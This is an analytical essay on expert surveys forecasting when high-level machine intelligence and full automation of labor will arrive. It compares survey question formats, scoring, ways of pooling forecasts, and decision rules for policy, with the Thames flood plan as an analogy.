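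These events show that the researchers' central dates were much too late, but they are little evidence of which format is better. The figures of 27, 34 and 43 years all combine both formats. Forecasters outside the surveys also expected a longer wait. According to Mowshowitz, Metaculus forecasts pointed to about 2035 just before the Riemann proof, and to the 2040s as recently as July, although some users had probably not updated their numbers. A badly chosen survey format can't explain an error that many people also made outside the surveys.

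One very early arrival doesn't prove that the forecast was unreasonable. If a problem has the same chance of being solved each year and a 50% chance of being solved within 27 years, it has about a 7% chance of being solved in the first three. In 2023, researchers forecast dates for 39 tasks. Even if all 39 forecasts were well calibrated, we should expect the worst miss so far to be something like this.

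### Scoring every milestone at the same year

Judging dates by the milestones that have already arrived makes whichever format gives earlier dates look better for now. If a milestone arrives in 2026, we know that a forecast of 2050 was too late, but we can't know that such a forecast was too early until 2050 has passed without the milestone. So far, then, every distant date that events have proved wrong was too late.

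Suppose two groups forecast 100 milestones. The fixed-probability group puts the 50% date for each milestone 10 years away, and the fixed-year group puts it 20 years away. Both assume that a milestone that hasn't arrived has the same chance of arriving each year, and the fixed-year group is exactly right. The fixed-probability group's forecast then implies a 19% chance that a given milestone arrives within three years, and the fixed-year group's implies 10%. After three years, about 10 of the 100 milestones will have arrived, all before both groups' 50% dates and therefore closer to the fixed-probability group's. The table shows each group's average Brier score.

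| Milestones scored | Fixed-probability group (19%) | Fixed-year group (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 10 that arrived | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| All 100 | 0.098 | 0.090 |

The fixed-year group looks worse if we score only the milestones that have arrived, even though its forecasts were perfect. It scores better once we include the 90 that haven't, because the other group was too confident that they would have arrived. A fair test therefore uses the same year for both formats and scores the probability each gave to every milestone arriving by then, whether or not it did.

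Researchers can now begin to run this test on the 2016 survey, because the first of its fixed-year dates, 10 years ahead, came in mid-2026. "Feasible" allows a lab almost a year to do the work, so a scorer following Levermore's rule would count achievements up to about mid-2027, including the Riemann proof where it is relevant.

The fixed-probability answers are unusually easy to use for the date 10 years after the survey. For 24 of the 32 milestones, one of the typical dates falls exactly then, so finding the probability doesn't require fitting a curve. It is 50% for 15 milestones, 90% for six and 10% for three.

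Whether the fixed-probability format did better on the 15 milestones at 50% depends on how many have arrived. When two forecasts each give a single probability to the same set of events, the higher one gets the better Brier score if the share of events that happen is above the midpoint between them. For the Top 40 song, the midpoint between 50% and 27.5% is about 39%. If the fixed-year group had given 27.5% to all 15 milestones, the fixed-probability group would score better if at least six had arrived. Levermore had already counted six by February 2023, including transcribing speech and writing simple Python programs. If eight have arrived by now, 50% scores better than any lower figure the fixed-year group might have given to all 15.

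In practice, the fixed-year group didn't give all 15 milestones the same figure. Levermore's comparison included nine of them. The groups gave the same probability for three of those nine, so those three can't show which group was more accurate. The result on the nine would depend on the other six, including the Taylor Swift song, for which the fixed-year group gave the higher probability. These six aren't independent tests, because the same advances in AI could bring several at once. In a decade when AI progressed faster than researchers expected, anything that made their dates earlier would have improved their scores, including a tendency to forget that some milestones might never arrive.

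A better version would use each person's answers instead of typical ones. Each researcher saw four of the milestones. AI Impacts assigned the formats at random, so an analyst could compare the two groups' average scores directly. For many people in the fixed-probability group, she would have to estimate the 10-year probability from the dates they named. She should check whether the result changes when she draws a straight line between those dates instead of fitting a gamma curve.

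HLMI itself provides almost no evidence yet about which format is more accurate. In 2016, the typical fixed-year answer gave it a 1% chance of arriving within 10 years, while the typical fixed-probability dates imply about 7%. HLMI hasn't arrived, so their Brier scores are 0.0001 and about 0.004, both close to perfect. The corresponding probabilities for 2036 are 10% and about 18%, still a small difference to judge from one event. The formats only differ widely around 2056, for which the fixed-year group gave 30% and the fixed-probability group 50%.

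The 2023 survey will allow a much stronger test of the milestones, because about 250 people answered about each one, but its first fixed-year date is in 2033. To get an answer sooner, surveyors could randomly assign people to the two formats for several dozen milestones that might arrive within a year or two, and score them all on the same day.

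## Does pooling remove the inconsistency?

Until someone runs that test, anyone who wants a single curve for HLMI has to combine the two formats. Publishing one curve removes the visible conflict, but the curve depends on the analyst's choice of pooling rule and on how many people received each question. If one format gives misleading dates, part of that error remains in the combined curve.

### Four ways to pool

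*Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (Taylor and Meng, 2023) describes two basic ways to combine forecasts. If each expert's forecast is drawn as a curve on a graph with years along the bottom and probability up the side, vertical averaging takes the average height of the curves at a given year, while horizontal averaging takes the average of the years in which the curves reach a given probability.

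In the table, n is the number of experts, Fᵢ(t) is the probability that expert i gives to arrival by year t, and tᵢ(p) is the year in which that expert's curve reaches probability p.

| Pooling rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | F(t) = [F₁(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n |
| Mean of years | t(p) = [t₁(p) + … + tₙ(p)] / n |
| Median | F(t) = middle value of F₁(t), …, Fₙ(t) |
| Geometric mean of odds | o(t) = [o₁(t) × … × oₙ(t)]^(1/n), where oᵢ(t) = Fᵢ(t) / [1 − Fᵢ(t)] |

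The last rule gives odds, which the analyst converts to a probability with F(t) = o(t) / [1 + o(t)]. She can also give some experts more weight, such as those who did well on seed questions. If experts state ranges, she needs the separate rules for ranges.

### The 2023 answers

Adamczewski published the raw answers to the 2023 ESPAI. The table shows the median answer to each question, with the 15th and 85th percentiles in brackets.

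| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 (2–20) | 40 (10–100) |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 (7–50) | 70 (20–200) |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 (15–100) | 100 (35–500) |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% (0–50%) | 0% (0–10%) |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% (4–75%) | 2% (0–30%) |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% (10–95%) | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% (0–60%) |

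Suppose one forecaster gave the median HLMI answers in the fixed-probability format and another gave those in the fixed-year format. The first gives HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years, and the second gives it 30%. The mean of the two probabilities is 40%. The geometric mean of their odds, 1 and 3/7, is about 0.655, which is a probability of 39.6%.

To compare the two at other dates, we can draw straight lines between each forecaster's answers.

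| Years from 2023 | Fixed-probability | Fixed-year | Mean of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23.3% | 10% | 16.7% | 15.5% |
| 20 | 50% | 30% | 40% | 39.6% |
| 40 | 76.7% | 50% | 63.3% | 64.4% |

After year 20, the fixed-probability line rises by 1.33 points a year and the fixed-year line by 1 point, so their mean rises by about 1.17 points a year. The mean is 40% at year 20 and takes another 8.6 years to reach 50%, which puts the pooled median about 29 years away. The geometric mean of odds reaches 50% at the same time, because with two forecasters both pooling rules give 50% when one forecaster's probability of arrival equals the other's probability of no arrival. Averaging the two 50% dates, 20 and 40 years, gives 30 years.

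With two forecasters this close together, the pooling rule hardly matters. It matters much more when pooling individual respondents, whose answers run from 0% to 100%. Grace and colleagues took the mean of all the individual curves to get their published date of 2047, or 24 years away. That is five years earlier than the date from pooling the median answers, partly because a minority of high probabilities raises a mean more than a median. Among people given fixed-year questions, the mean chance of HLMI was 34.7% within 20 years and 54.6% within 40, compared with medians of 30% and 50%.

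Averaging years is impractical for ESPAI. The mean number of years respondents gave until a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000, while the median was 50. The mean is so large because the analysts recorded "never" answers as 100 million years, and one such answer in about 220 is enough to produce it. Averaging probabilities avoids this problem because a curve that takes 100 million years to rise is close to zero throughout this century, and would be just as close if the analysts had recorded 200 million instead. Grace and colleagues confirm that their choice of figure made no difference to their results.

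### What each rule preserves

Suppose Dana, Omar and Mei each divide their probability among three periods: before 2035, from 2035 to 2060, and after 2060 or never. Dana gives 50% to the first period, Omar to the second and Mei to the third. Each gives the other two periods 25% apiece. To find the pooled chance of arrival in the middle period, an analyst can pool their three answers about that period, or she can pool their cumulative probability curves and subtract the height in 2035 from the height in 2060.

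| Pooling rule | Middle period, pooled directly | Middle period, from the pooled curve | Sum of the three periods, each pooled directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 33% | 33% | 100% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 32.5% | 35% | 97% |
| Median | 25% | 50% | 75% |

Only the mean gives the same answer both ways. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* uses a version of this example to argue against the geometric mean. One of three events has to happen, but the geometric mean gives each a probability of 32.5%, for a total of only 97.5%. An analyst could scale these up to total 100%, but the chance of arrival before 2035 would then depend on whether anyone had asked about the other two periods. When there are at least three possible outcomes, only weighted averages of probabilities always avoid this problem.

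All four rules preserve simple implications between events. If every respondent gives FAOL at least as high a probability as HLMI, the pooled probability of FAOL will also be at least as high, because raising the inputs never lowers the result. But this is guaranteed only if every respondent answered both questions coherently, and ESPAI put the two questions to different people. To make the pooled forecasts coherent, the analyst therefore has to repair the answers as well as pool them.

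A different advantage of the geometric mean is that a group gets the same result whether it pools its beliefs before or after updating on evidence that everyone interprets in the same way. The geometric mean is the simplest case of the logarithmic pool, which raises each expert's probability density to the power of that expert's weight, multiplies the densities together, and rescales the result so that it adds up to 100%. Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that, under certain conditions, the logarithmic pool is the only rule with this property.

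The mean of probabilities can fail this test badly. Suppose Dana gives HLMI within 20 years a 90% chance and Omar gives it 1%. They then learn of a new result that is twice as likely if HLMI will arrive within that time as if it won't. If the analyst averages first, she gets 45.5%, which the new result raises to 62.5%. If Dana and Omar update first, they move to 94.7% and 2.0%, and the average is only 48.4%. The geometric mean gives the same answer in either order.

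This isn't clearly a fault in the mean, though. Dana thought the new result was more likely than Omar did, so its appearance is some evidence that she is the better forecaster. Updating the average in effect gives her more weight, whereas averaging their updated beliefs with the old equal weights does not.

### Why median years and median probabilities agree

With the median, pooling probabilities and pooling years give the same result, so an analyst doesn't have to choose between them. Adamczewski thought this was probably a theorem but had not looked for a proof. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (Hora, Fransen and colleagues, 2013) had already shown that it holds under certain conditions.

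A short proof works for an odd number of experts whose curves rise continuously. For any year t, let p be the median of the experts' probabilities. At least half of the curves are at or above p in year t. These curves have reached p by then, so at least half of the experts' dates for p are no later than t. At least half of the curves are also at or below p in year t. These can't have reached p before t, so at least half of the dates are no earlier than t. The median date for p is therefore t, and both methods put the same point on the graph for every year.

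With an even number of experts, analysts usually average the two middle values, and the methods can then give slightly different results. For the two HLMI forecasters, the median is the same as the mean, which is 29 years if we average probabilities and 30 if we average years. With hundreds of respondents, the two middle answers are normally so close that this doesn't matter.

### Pools that are too cautious or too confident

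Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that a weighted average of different calibrated forecasts is never itself calibrated. The average is too cautious. Suppose Dana and Omar both start at 50% on some event, and each then finds independent evidence that is four times as likely if the event will happen than if it won't. Both move to 80%, so their average is 80%, but their combined evidence favors the event by 16 to 1, which justifies 94%.

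The more forecasters disagree, the more underconfident their average becomes. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) shows that, for a family of scoring rules, the underconfidence is exactly twice the expected disagreement. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* suggests dropping the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging. Hora, Fransen and colleagues found that the median is better calibrated than the mean when experts are independent and well calibrated.

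Few AI researchers are likely to meet either condition. They read many of the same papers, so their evidence overlaps, and experts in most fields give ranges that are too narrow. Averaging can help with narrow ranges because it widens the result. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, reports that when forecasters are overconfident, the mean of their probabilities can be better calibrated than the individual forecasts, but it may stay overconfident if they all think alike.

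*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* shows that averaging years makes a narrower curve than averaging probabilities, although both have the same mean. This is why Bamber and colleagues objected to averaging quantiles in the ice-sheet forecasts. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, shows that averaging probabilities gives a pooled curve whose variance is the average of the experts' variances plus the variance of their mean dates. Averaging years removes the second term. Suppose Dana expects HLMI in 10 years and Omar in 50, each with a standard deviation of 5 years. Averaging probabilities gives a standard deviation of about 21 years, but averaging years gives 5, as if both had expected HLMI in 30 years.

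Cooke also extended the earlier calibration test from 33 expert panels to 49. Averaged quantiles failed in 28 of the 49, but averaged probabilities failed in only two. Results in other fields are mixed. According to Taylor and Meng, averaging quantiles did better for professional forecasts of the US economy, while some studies of electricity prices have favoured one method and some the other. ESPAI resembles Cooke's panels more closely, since it relies on human judgement about unfamiliar quantities and its respondents disagree enormously. This is a good reason to avoid averaging years even if nobody answers "never".

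With a long enough record of past outcomes, an analyst could correct the pooled curve instead of arguing about the pooling rule. Taylor and Meng propose averaging at an angle between vertical and horizontal, chosen because it would have worked best in the past. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) describes corrections that stretch or squeeze an averaged forecast until it fits earlier outcomes, a method that others have applied to daily temperatures and stock returns. HLMI has no earlier outcomes to use. The narrower ESPAI milestones might provide some, but the analyst would have to assume that researchers make the same kind of mistake about a single task, such as folding laundry, as they do about all tasks together.

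### The survey's design sets part of the answer

AI Impacts gave half its respondents fixed-probability questions and half fixed-year questions. If it had given two-thirds of them fixed-probability questions and counted everyone equally, the pooled chance of HLMI within 20 years in the worked example would have been (50 + 50 + 30) / 3, or 43%. If it had given two-thirds fixed-year questions instead, the pooled chance would have been 37%.

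| Fixed-probability to fixed-year respondents | Chance of HLMI within 20 years | Years until a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 43% | 25 |
| 1:1 | 40% | 29 |
| 1:2 | 37% | 32 |

As with coherent repair, the result depends on how many people get each question, and here that can shift it by as much as seven years. Weighting the two groups equally removes the effect of an uneven split, but it gives the right answer only if the two formats are wrong by equal amounts in opposite directions.

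The pooled median also depends on how many people were given each format. If everyone given one format answered 50% and everyone given the other answered 30%, a 2:1 split between the formats would make the pooled median equal the majority's answer. Real answers to the two formats overlap a great deal, so the effect would be smaller in practice.

### Why a narrow confidence band misleads

A larger survey reduces random error but not bias. Suppose respondents' probabilities for HLMI within 20 years have a standard deviation of s = 30 percentage points, and the pooled figure is biased by b = 10 points, as it would be in the example if one of the formats were exactly right. With n respondents, the expected squared error of the pooled figure is b² + s²/n.

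| Respondents | 95% margin for random error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±5.9 points | 10.4 points |
| 1,700 | ±1.4 points | 10.0 points |
| 100,000 | ±0.2 points | 10.0 points |

With 1,700 people, roughly the number who answered about HLMI in 2023, the band around 40% would run from 38.6% to 41.4%. It would exclude the typical answers from both formats, including the one we have supposed is right.

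The early ESPAI charts have a band of this kind around the pooled curve. The analysts calculated it by repeatedly drawing new samples from their respondents and recording how much the average changed. The band became visibly thinner between 2022 and 2023, when the number of people answering about HLMI rose from 461 to 1,714, an increase that alone should roughly halve the width. Grace and colleagues warn in their caption that the thinner band reflects the larger sample and that respondents' predictions had not converged.

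Adamczewski replaced the band with one that shows the middle half of individual curves. A band containing 95% of them would have covered almost the whole chart. Respondents may not realise how widely they differ. Of the 671 asked in the 2023 survey how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, only 10% said "a lot" and 44% said "not much". Adamczewski is most confident about the change to showing the spread of answers, and it is hard to argue against. But the spread still combines disagreement between people with the effect of the questions they received.

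### Curve fitting matters little

To combine the formats, an analyst needs a full probability curve for each person, because people who name years and people who give probabilities have answered at different points on their curves. ESPAI's gamma curves have only two adjustable parameters, so each can pass through any two of a person's three answers but usually misses the third.

Adamczewski found that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. The fitting method often matched two of a respondent's three answers exactly and ignored the third, which was always the one at 10% or 90%. One respondent gave the event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, reducing the chance that it would take longer from 10% to 0.02%.

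The method allowed this because it minimised squared differences between probabilities. On that measure, turning 90% into 99.98% is no worse than turning 50% into 60%. Adamczewski prefers the log loss,

−Σ [pᵢ log qᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) log(1 − qᵢ)],

where pᵢ is the probability in the person's answer and qᵢ is the fitted curve's probability for the same year. It grows without limit as a curve approaches certainty about something the respondent doubted. Adamczewski also built more flexible curves that pass through all three answers. Their mathematics is proprietary, but anyone can download the fitted curves and the rest of the code.

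Neither change made much difference to the pooled results, and nor did using other families of curves, such as the Weibull. This may be because most of the original fits were acceptable, though Adamczewski doesn't fully understand how such lopsided errors could matter so little. A gamma curve may therefore misrepresent an individual's forecast, but bad curve fitting did not cause the gap between formats or the gap between HLMI and FAOL.

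### The pooling rule matters a lot

Using the median of the probabilities instead of the mean had a much larger effect. In every case Adamczewski plotted, the median curve starts below the mean curve and later rises above it, so it is steeper and the forecast looks more certain.

The FAOL answers show why. For 2040 and 2060, most people's curves give FAOL a very low probability, but a few give it a high one, which pulls up the mean. For 2080 and 2100, there are two large groups, one near 0% and the other near 100%. Most people are nearly certain that FAOL will have happened by 2500, but a minority still gives it little chance, which holds the mean down. If just over a fifth of the panel thinks that FAOL will never happen, the mean can't reach 80% in any year, but the median can, because it doesn't depend on how far the minority's probabilities fall below it.

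Adamczewski would have liked to try the geometric mean of odds, which responds more to extreme forecasts. If one person says 10% and another says 1%, the geometric mean is 3.2%, and if the second person says 0.1% instead, it falls to 1.0%. The ordinary mean in the same case only falls from 5.5% to 5.05%. But a single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean 0%, and a single answer of 100% makes it 100%. If the panel includes both, the result is undefined. Such answers are common in ESPAI, where at least half of the people asked for the chance of FAOL within 10 years said 0%.

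Suppose nine people give HLMI a 40% chance and a tenth person gives it 0%. The analyst can replace extreme answers like the 0% with milder ones, but the result then depends on the cutoff she chooses.

| Treatment of the 0% answer | Pooled probability |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean, 0% replaced by 10% | 35.8% |
| Geometric mean, 0% replaced by 1% | 30.5% |
| Geometric mean, 0% replaced by 0.01% | 21.7% |
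| Ordinary mean, 0% left as it is | 36% |

In the real data too, the ordinary mean was close to a geometric mean that treated every probability below 10% as 10% and every probability above 90% as 90%. Adamczewski considers this extreme trimming, especially as ESPAI asks people for the dates by which they think the probability will reach 10% and 90%.

Whether extreme answers deserve more influence depends on why people give them. *Average probabilities, not log odds* points out that one unreliable person can move an average of log odds as far as they like, but has limited influence on an average of probabilities. Commenters replied that both the median and the average of log odds have done better than the average of probabilities on Metaculus's yes-or-no questions. That record is useful evidence about practised forecasters who get regular feedback, but someone who types 0% into a survey after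 a minute's thought may only mean "very unlikely".

That leaves the mean and the median. The choice between them affects the curve more than any other choice, but it also has the least support. Adamczewski chose the median because it gives the same curve whether we pool years or probabilities, but has "very low" confidence that it improves on the mean.

### One forecast for tasks and occupations

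Adamczewski also merged the HLMI and FAOL answers. More people had answered about HLMI, so Adamczewski resampled the FAOL answers to give the two questions equal weight. The first two rows of the table use the original method. With that method, Adamczewski calculated a FAOL median of 2110, whereas the published median is 2116.

| Forecast | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
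| HLMI, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL merged, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The merged forecast gives an 80% chance by 2103, earlier than either of the forecasts above it. The earlier date comes almost entirely from switching the pooling rule from the mean of probabilities to the median. With the mean, the merged curve would lie between the other two in every year, so its 80% date would fall between 2110 and 2843. A reader who saw only the merged figures could not tell how much of the change came from including occupations and how much from the new pooling rule.

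Because a median date alone hides the uncertainty, Adamczewski recommends quoting the 20% and 80% dates together and showing how much respondents disagree. The middle half of respondents gave probabilities of 1% to 60% for arrival by 2048 and 25% to 100% for arrival by 2103.

The main argument for merging the HLMI and FAOL forecasts is that readers may otherwise hear about only one of them. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that quoted a date or probability for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those quoted only HLMI, and one quoted both. The sample is small, but it suggests that publishing two forecasts side by side doesn't ensure that people hear about both. A single forecast would at least include the FAOL answers that most of these articles left out.

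The two questions can also be read as describing the same event. The forum post *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* reports that Grace meant "task" as a very general term that covers whole occupations. If respondents had understood the questions this way, averaging across the 69-year gap would make as much sense as averaging across the two formats.

The case against merging is that many respondents may have been thinking of adoption when they answered about FAOL. If so, 2047 and 2116 could both be reasonable dates for different events, and the merged median of 2073 would be a forecast of neither. Merging also hides the earliest dates, since the HLMI answers imply a 20% chance by 2031 but the merged curve doesn't reach 20% until 2048. And because FAOL forecasts have changed much more between surveys than HLMI forecasts, a merged series could show large changes of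 opinion that people asked about HLMI don't share.

Adamczewski's concession that expert opinion may be "undefined" also counts against merging HLMI and FAOL. It is still consistent to merge the two question formats, as Grace and colleagues have always done, because "By what year is there a 50% chance?" and "What is the chance by 2043?" are about the same curve whatever the respondent thinks HLMI means. HLMI and FAOL share a curve only if respondents interpret both definitions in a particular way, and nobody has checked whether they do.

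An analyst who wants one headline forecast could print it with the four curves behind it, one for each combination of format and event. Adamczewski agrees that the separate results should be available. Readers could then see that the merged dates are a compromise between groups that gave very different answers, and work out how the dates would change if they trusted one group more than another.

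## How should policy use dates that conflict?

Policymakers can often make a good decision without settling which arrival date is right, because they only need to know whether high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is likely enough for a measure to be worth its cost. Some critics want to keep such probabilities out of policy altogether, but policymakers who use them can start with a simple break-even test.

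Suppose a measure costs C and prevents a loss of L if HLMI arrives within 20 years. If the probability of arrival in that time is p, the expected loss without the measure is pL. The measure is worth taking if pL is greater than C, or equivalently if p is greater than C/L.

In the 2023 ESPAI, the typical answers put p at 50% in the fixed-probability format and 30% in the fixed-year format. If a measure costs $1 billion and averts a loss of $10 billion, the break-even probability is 10%, and the measure is worth taking under both formats. If it costs $7 billion, the break-even probability is 70%, and it isn't worth taking under either. The formats lead to different decisions only if the break-even probability, C/L, is between 30% and 50%.

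The gap between tasks and occupations is a bigger problem. The typical fixed-year answer gives FAOL a 2% chance within 20 years. If we treat 2% as an upper limit on the chance of HLMI, the answers conflict on whether to adopt any measure with a break-even probability between 2% and 50%, including the $1 billion one.

The test also assumes that the measure works immediately. Suppose a retraining scheme takes 10 years to set up, so that it helps only if HLMI arrives in the second half of the 20 years. Linear interpolation between the typical answers gives a chance of about 27% in the fixed-probability format and 20% in the fixed-year format. The gap between the formats shrinks from 20 points to 7 because the fixed-probability answers also imply a higher chance that HLMI will arrive before the scheme is ready. Both chances are well below the original 50% and 30%, so a slow scheme has to be cheaper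 to be worth starting.

### When the break-even point falls between the answers

A measure that costs $4.5 billion and averts a loss of $10 billion, for example, has a break-even probability of 45%. A government should therefore act if it trusts the fixed-probability answer but wait if it trusts the fixed-year answer. The table gives the expected costs in billions of dollars. An option's regret is how much more it costs than the best option at the same probability.

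| Option | Expected cost at 30% | At 40% | At 50% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Act now | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

A government that averages the two answers gets 40% and waits, because waiting has an expected cost of 4 and acting costs 4.5. People who want to correct and average the experts' answers will naturally use this rule of minimizing expected cost. Its weakness is that the average depends on how much weight each format gets. Here the decision is fairly stable, since the average rises above 45% only if the fixed-probability format gets more than three-quarters of the weight.

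The same arithmetic gives the value of finding out which format is right. If each is equally likely to be right, a government that knew the answer would pay $3 billion half the time and $4.5 billion the other half, an average of $3.75 billion instead of $4 billion. The knowledge is therefore worth up to $250 million for this one decision, far more than a survey experiment would cost.

A more cautious government could judge each option by the probability in the range that is worst for it. Waiting does worst at 50%, where it costs 5. Acting costs 4.5 at any probability, so this government acts. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out axioms that justify this rule for people who dislike not knowing the probabilities. The rule is most attractive when a loss would be irreversible. But it disregards the rest of the range, so the government would act on a range of 2% to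 50% just as readily as on one of 49% to 50%, and a few extreme experts could decide the outcome by raising the top of the range.

Under the same rule, the government should judge a measure by the lowest probability in the range if the measure does most harm when HLMI arrives late, so the rule isn't always cautious about AI. Retraining can do this kind of harm by teaching skills that are out of date before anyone needs them.

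Another approach is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Waiting is 0.5 worse than acting if the right probability is 50%, whereas acting is 1.5 worse than waiting if it is 30%, so the government waits. The statistician Leonard Savage discussed this rule in 1951, and Charles Manski, one of the economists behind the dementia survey, has defended it for public policy. The rule takes account of both kinds of mistake, unlike the worst-probability rule. With two options like these, it always gives the same answer as using the midpoint of the range.

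The best-known objection to the regret rule is that an option nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose the government could also run a larger programme that costs 8. If HLMI arrives, the programme averts the loss and also earns 10, so its expected cost is 5 at a probability of 30% and 3 at 50%. Waiting and the larger programme could now each cost up to 2 more than the best option in expectation, while acting could cost at most 1.5 more. The government therefore switches from waiting to acting because the larger programme is available, even though it rejects that programme.

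The answer also changes if the government compares regret across outcomes instead of across probabilities. If HLMI arrives, waiting costs 5.5 more than acting would have. If it doesn't, acting costs 4.5 more than waiting would have. Acting now has the smaller maximum regret, though the forecasts are the same. Anyone who reports a decision based on regret should therefore state whether they compared outcomes or probabilities.

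For this measure, the three rules in the table disagree only if the break-even probability is between 40% and 50%. A government is unlikely to know the loss well enough to be confident that the probability falls in that range. If the loss is somewhere between $8 billion and $12 billion, the break-even probability could be anywhere from 38% to 56%. Better estimates of how HLMI would affect the economy might help more than choosing the right rule.

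### Looking for options that hold up

In 2003, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, described a different approach, now known as robust decision making. Analysts start with a plan instead of a forecast. They simulate the plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures and find the conditions in which it does unacceptably badly. Then they change the plan to protect against those conditions and test it again. They want a plan that does acceptably in most futures, even if it isn't the best in any.

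Instead of spending $4.5 billion on the measure now, the government could spend $1 billion on preparation and pay the $4.5 billion only if it gets a warning that HLMI is coming. This would cost $1 billion more than acting now if the warning comes, but the government may never have to pay the larger sum. The table shows the expected cost if HLMI has a 2%, 30% or 50% chance of arriving within 20 years.

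| Option | 2% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait and do nothing | 0.2 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Act now | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Prepare, if a warning always comes in time | 1.1 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| Prepare, if a warning comes in time half the time | 1.1 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| Prepare, if a warning never comes in time | 1.2 | 4.0 | 6.0 |

If a warning comes in at least 61% of the cases in which HLMI arrives, preparing costs less than waiting or acting now whether the probability of HLMI is 30% or 50%, so the government doesn't have to decide which question format to believe. If a warning comes in only half of those cases, preparing costs slightly more than the best option at 30% and at 50%, by less than $0.2 billion each time, but it is the cheapest of the three from about 36% to 48%. At 40%, for example, it costs $3.9 billion, compared with $4 billion for waiting and $4.5 billion for acting now. A government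 that wants to avoid large mistakes might still prefer to prepare. If warnings never come in time, preparing wastes $1 billion.

The analysis moves the argument from when HLMI will arrive to how good the warning will be, which people can investigate now. It still requires some judgements of probability. Someone has to choose which futures to simulate, and an analyst who leaves out arrival within five years in effect gives it a probability of zero. If a plan fails only in a strange combination of circumstances, the government has to decide whether that combination is likely enough to justify paying for protection against it.

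### Rising seas and the Thames Barrier

Climate scientists also have to advise governments about events they can't date with confidence. For its Sixth Assessment, the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, based its likely range for sea-level rise only on processes that scientists can project with at least medium confidence. It showed the less certain behaviour of the ice sheets in a separate range, built with a probability box, which encloses the probability curves from several methods instead of averaging them. The methods included structured expert judgement, which Bamber and his colleagues used for ice sheets.

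The IPCC also charted the results of the different methods side by side. It calls the spread between them deep uncertainty, since it comes from low agreement about which conceptual models are right. In a chart that extends to 2300, it gives a range of 1.7 to 6.8 metres of sea-level rise under very high emissions. A dashed line shows a "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline" in which the ice sheets become unstable. The IPCC left this storyline outside the likely range because it had low confidence in the projections, but kept it on the chart because it couldn't rule it out. A town building a promenade could reasonably use the likely range, while the owner of a coastal nuclear power station would also need the dashed line.

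AI Impacts could present its results similarly, with a band between the curves from the two formats and the FAOL answers outside it. Climate scientists can justify keeping the collapse of ice cliffs out of their main range by explaining why they understand it less well than the expansion of warming seawater. Nobody can yet give a comparable reason to trust the 34-year figure for HLMI more than the 17-year one, so both should be in the main range, and the layout would not help a government choose between them.

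A plan can depend less on forecast dates if the planners watch for signs that it is time to act. The best-known example is Thames Estuary 2100, the plan for protecting London from tidal floods. The Environment Agency, which is responsible for the plan, checks its indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten. The indicators include sea level, extreme water levels, how often the Thames Barrier closes and the condition of the flood defences (Environment Agency, 2021). *Adaptation thresholds and pathways for tidal flood risk management in London*, by Hall, Harvey and Manning, identifies physical thresholds for such a plan, such as the point at which London will need pumps as well as a movable barrier. A threshold like that remains useful even if the forecast of when the sea will reach it is wrong.

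The Thames Estuary 2100 plan combines observations with dates. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* describes the changes from the plan's first full review.

| Task | Deadline in the 2012 plan | Deadline in the 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose how to replace or upgrade the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
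| Have the new arrangement working | 2070 | 2070 |

Sea level had risen about as fast as the original planners expected, so 2070 remained the date when London would need a new barrier. But *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) explains that the rising sea was making the existing barrier close more often, which suggested that the upstream defences might need raising earlier. The government's deadline for deciding the barrier's future moved ten years earlier because the agency wanted more time for planning and approval before construction. It allowed 30 years between the decision and the opening instead of 20.

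The Environment Agency still uses forecasts. It relies on the latest climate projections when it considers switching from one set of defences to another, according to its *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021). It uses observations to revise the dates and projections to judge how long it can safely wait.

### Why AI may give less warning than the sea

The Thames plan works because the sea rises slowly enough for the agency to start building decades ahead. AI may advance too quickly for that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit, reports that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete with an 80% success rate had been doubling about every seven months. A task's length is the time it takes a human professional.

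Suppose a government wants to be ready when agents can do a month's work, or about 170 hours, and decides to act when they can do 8 hours' work. That is 4.4 doublings, so it would have about two and a half years' warning. A law that took three years to pass and enforce would come too late. To have three years' warning, the government would have to act when agents can do about five hours' work.

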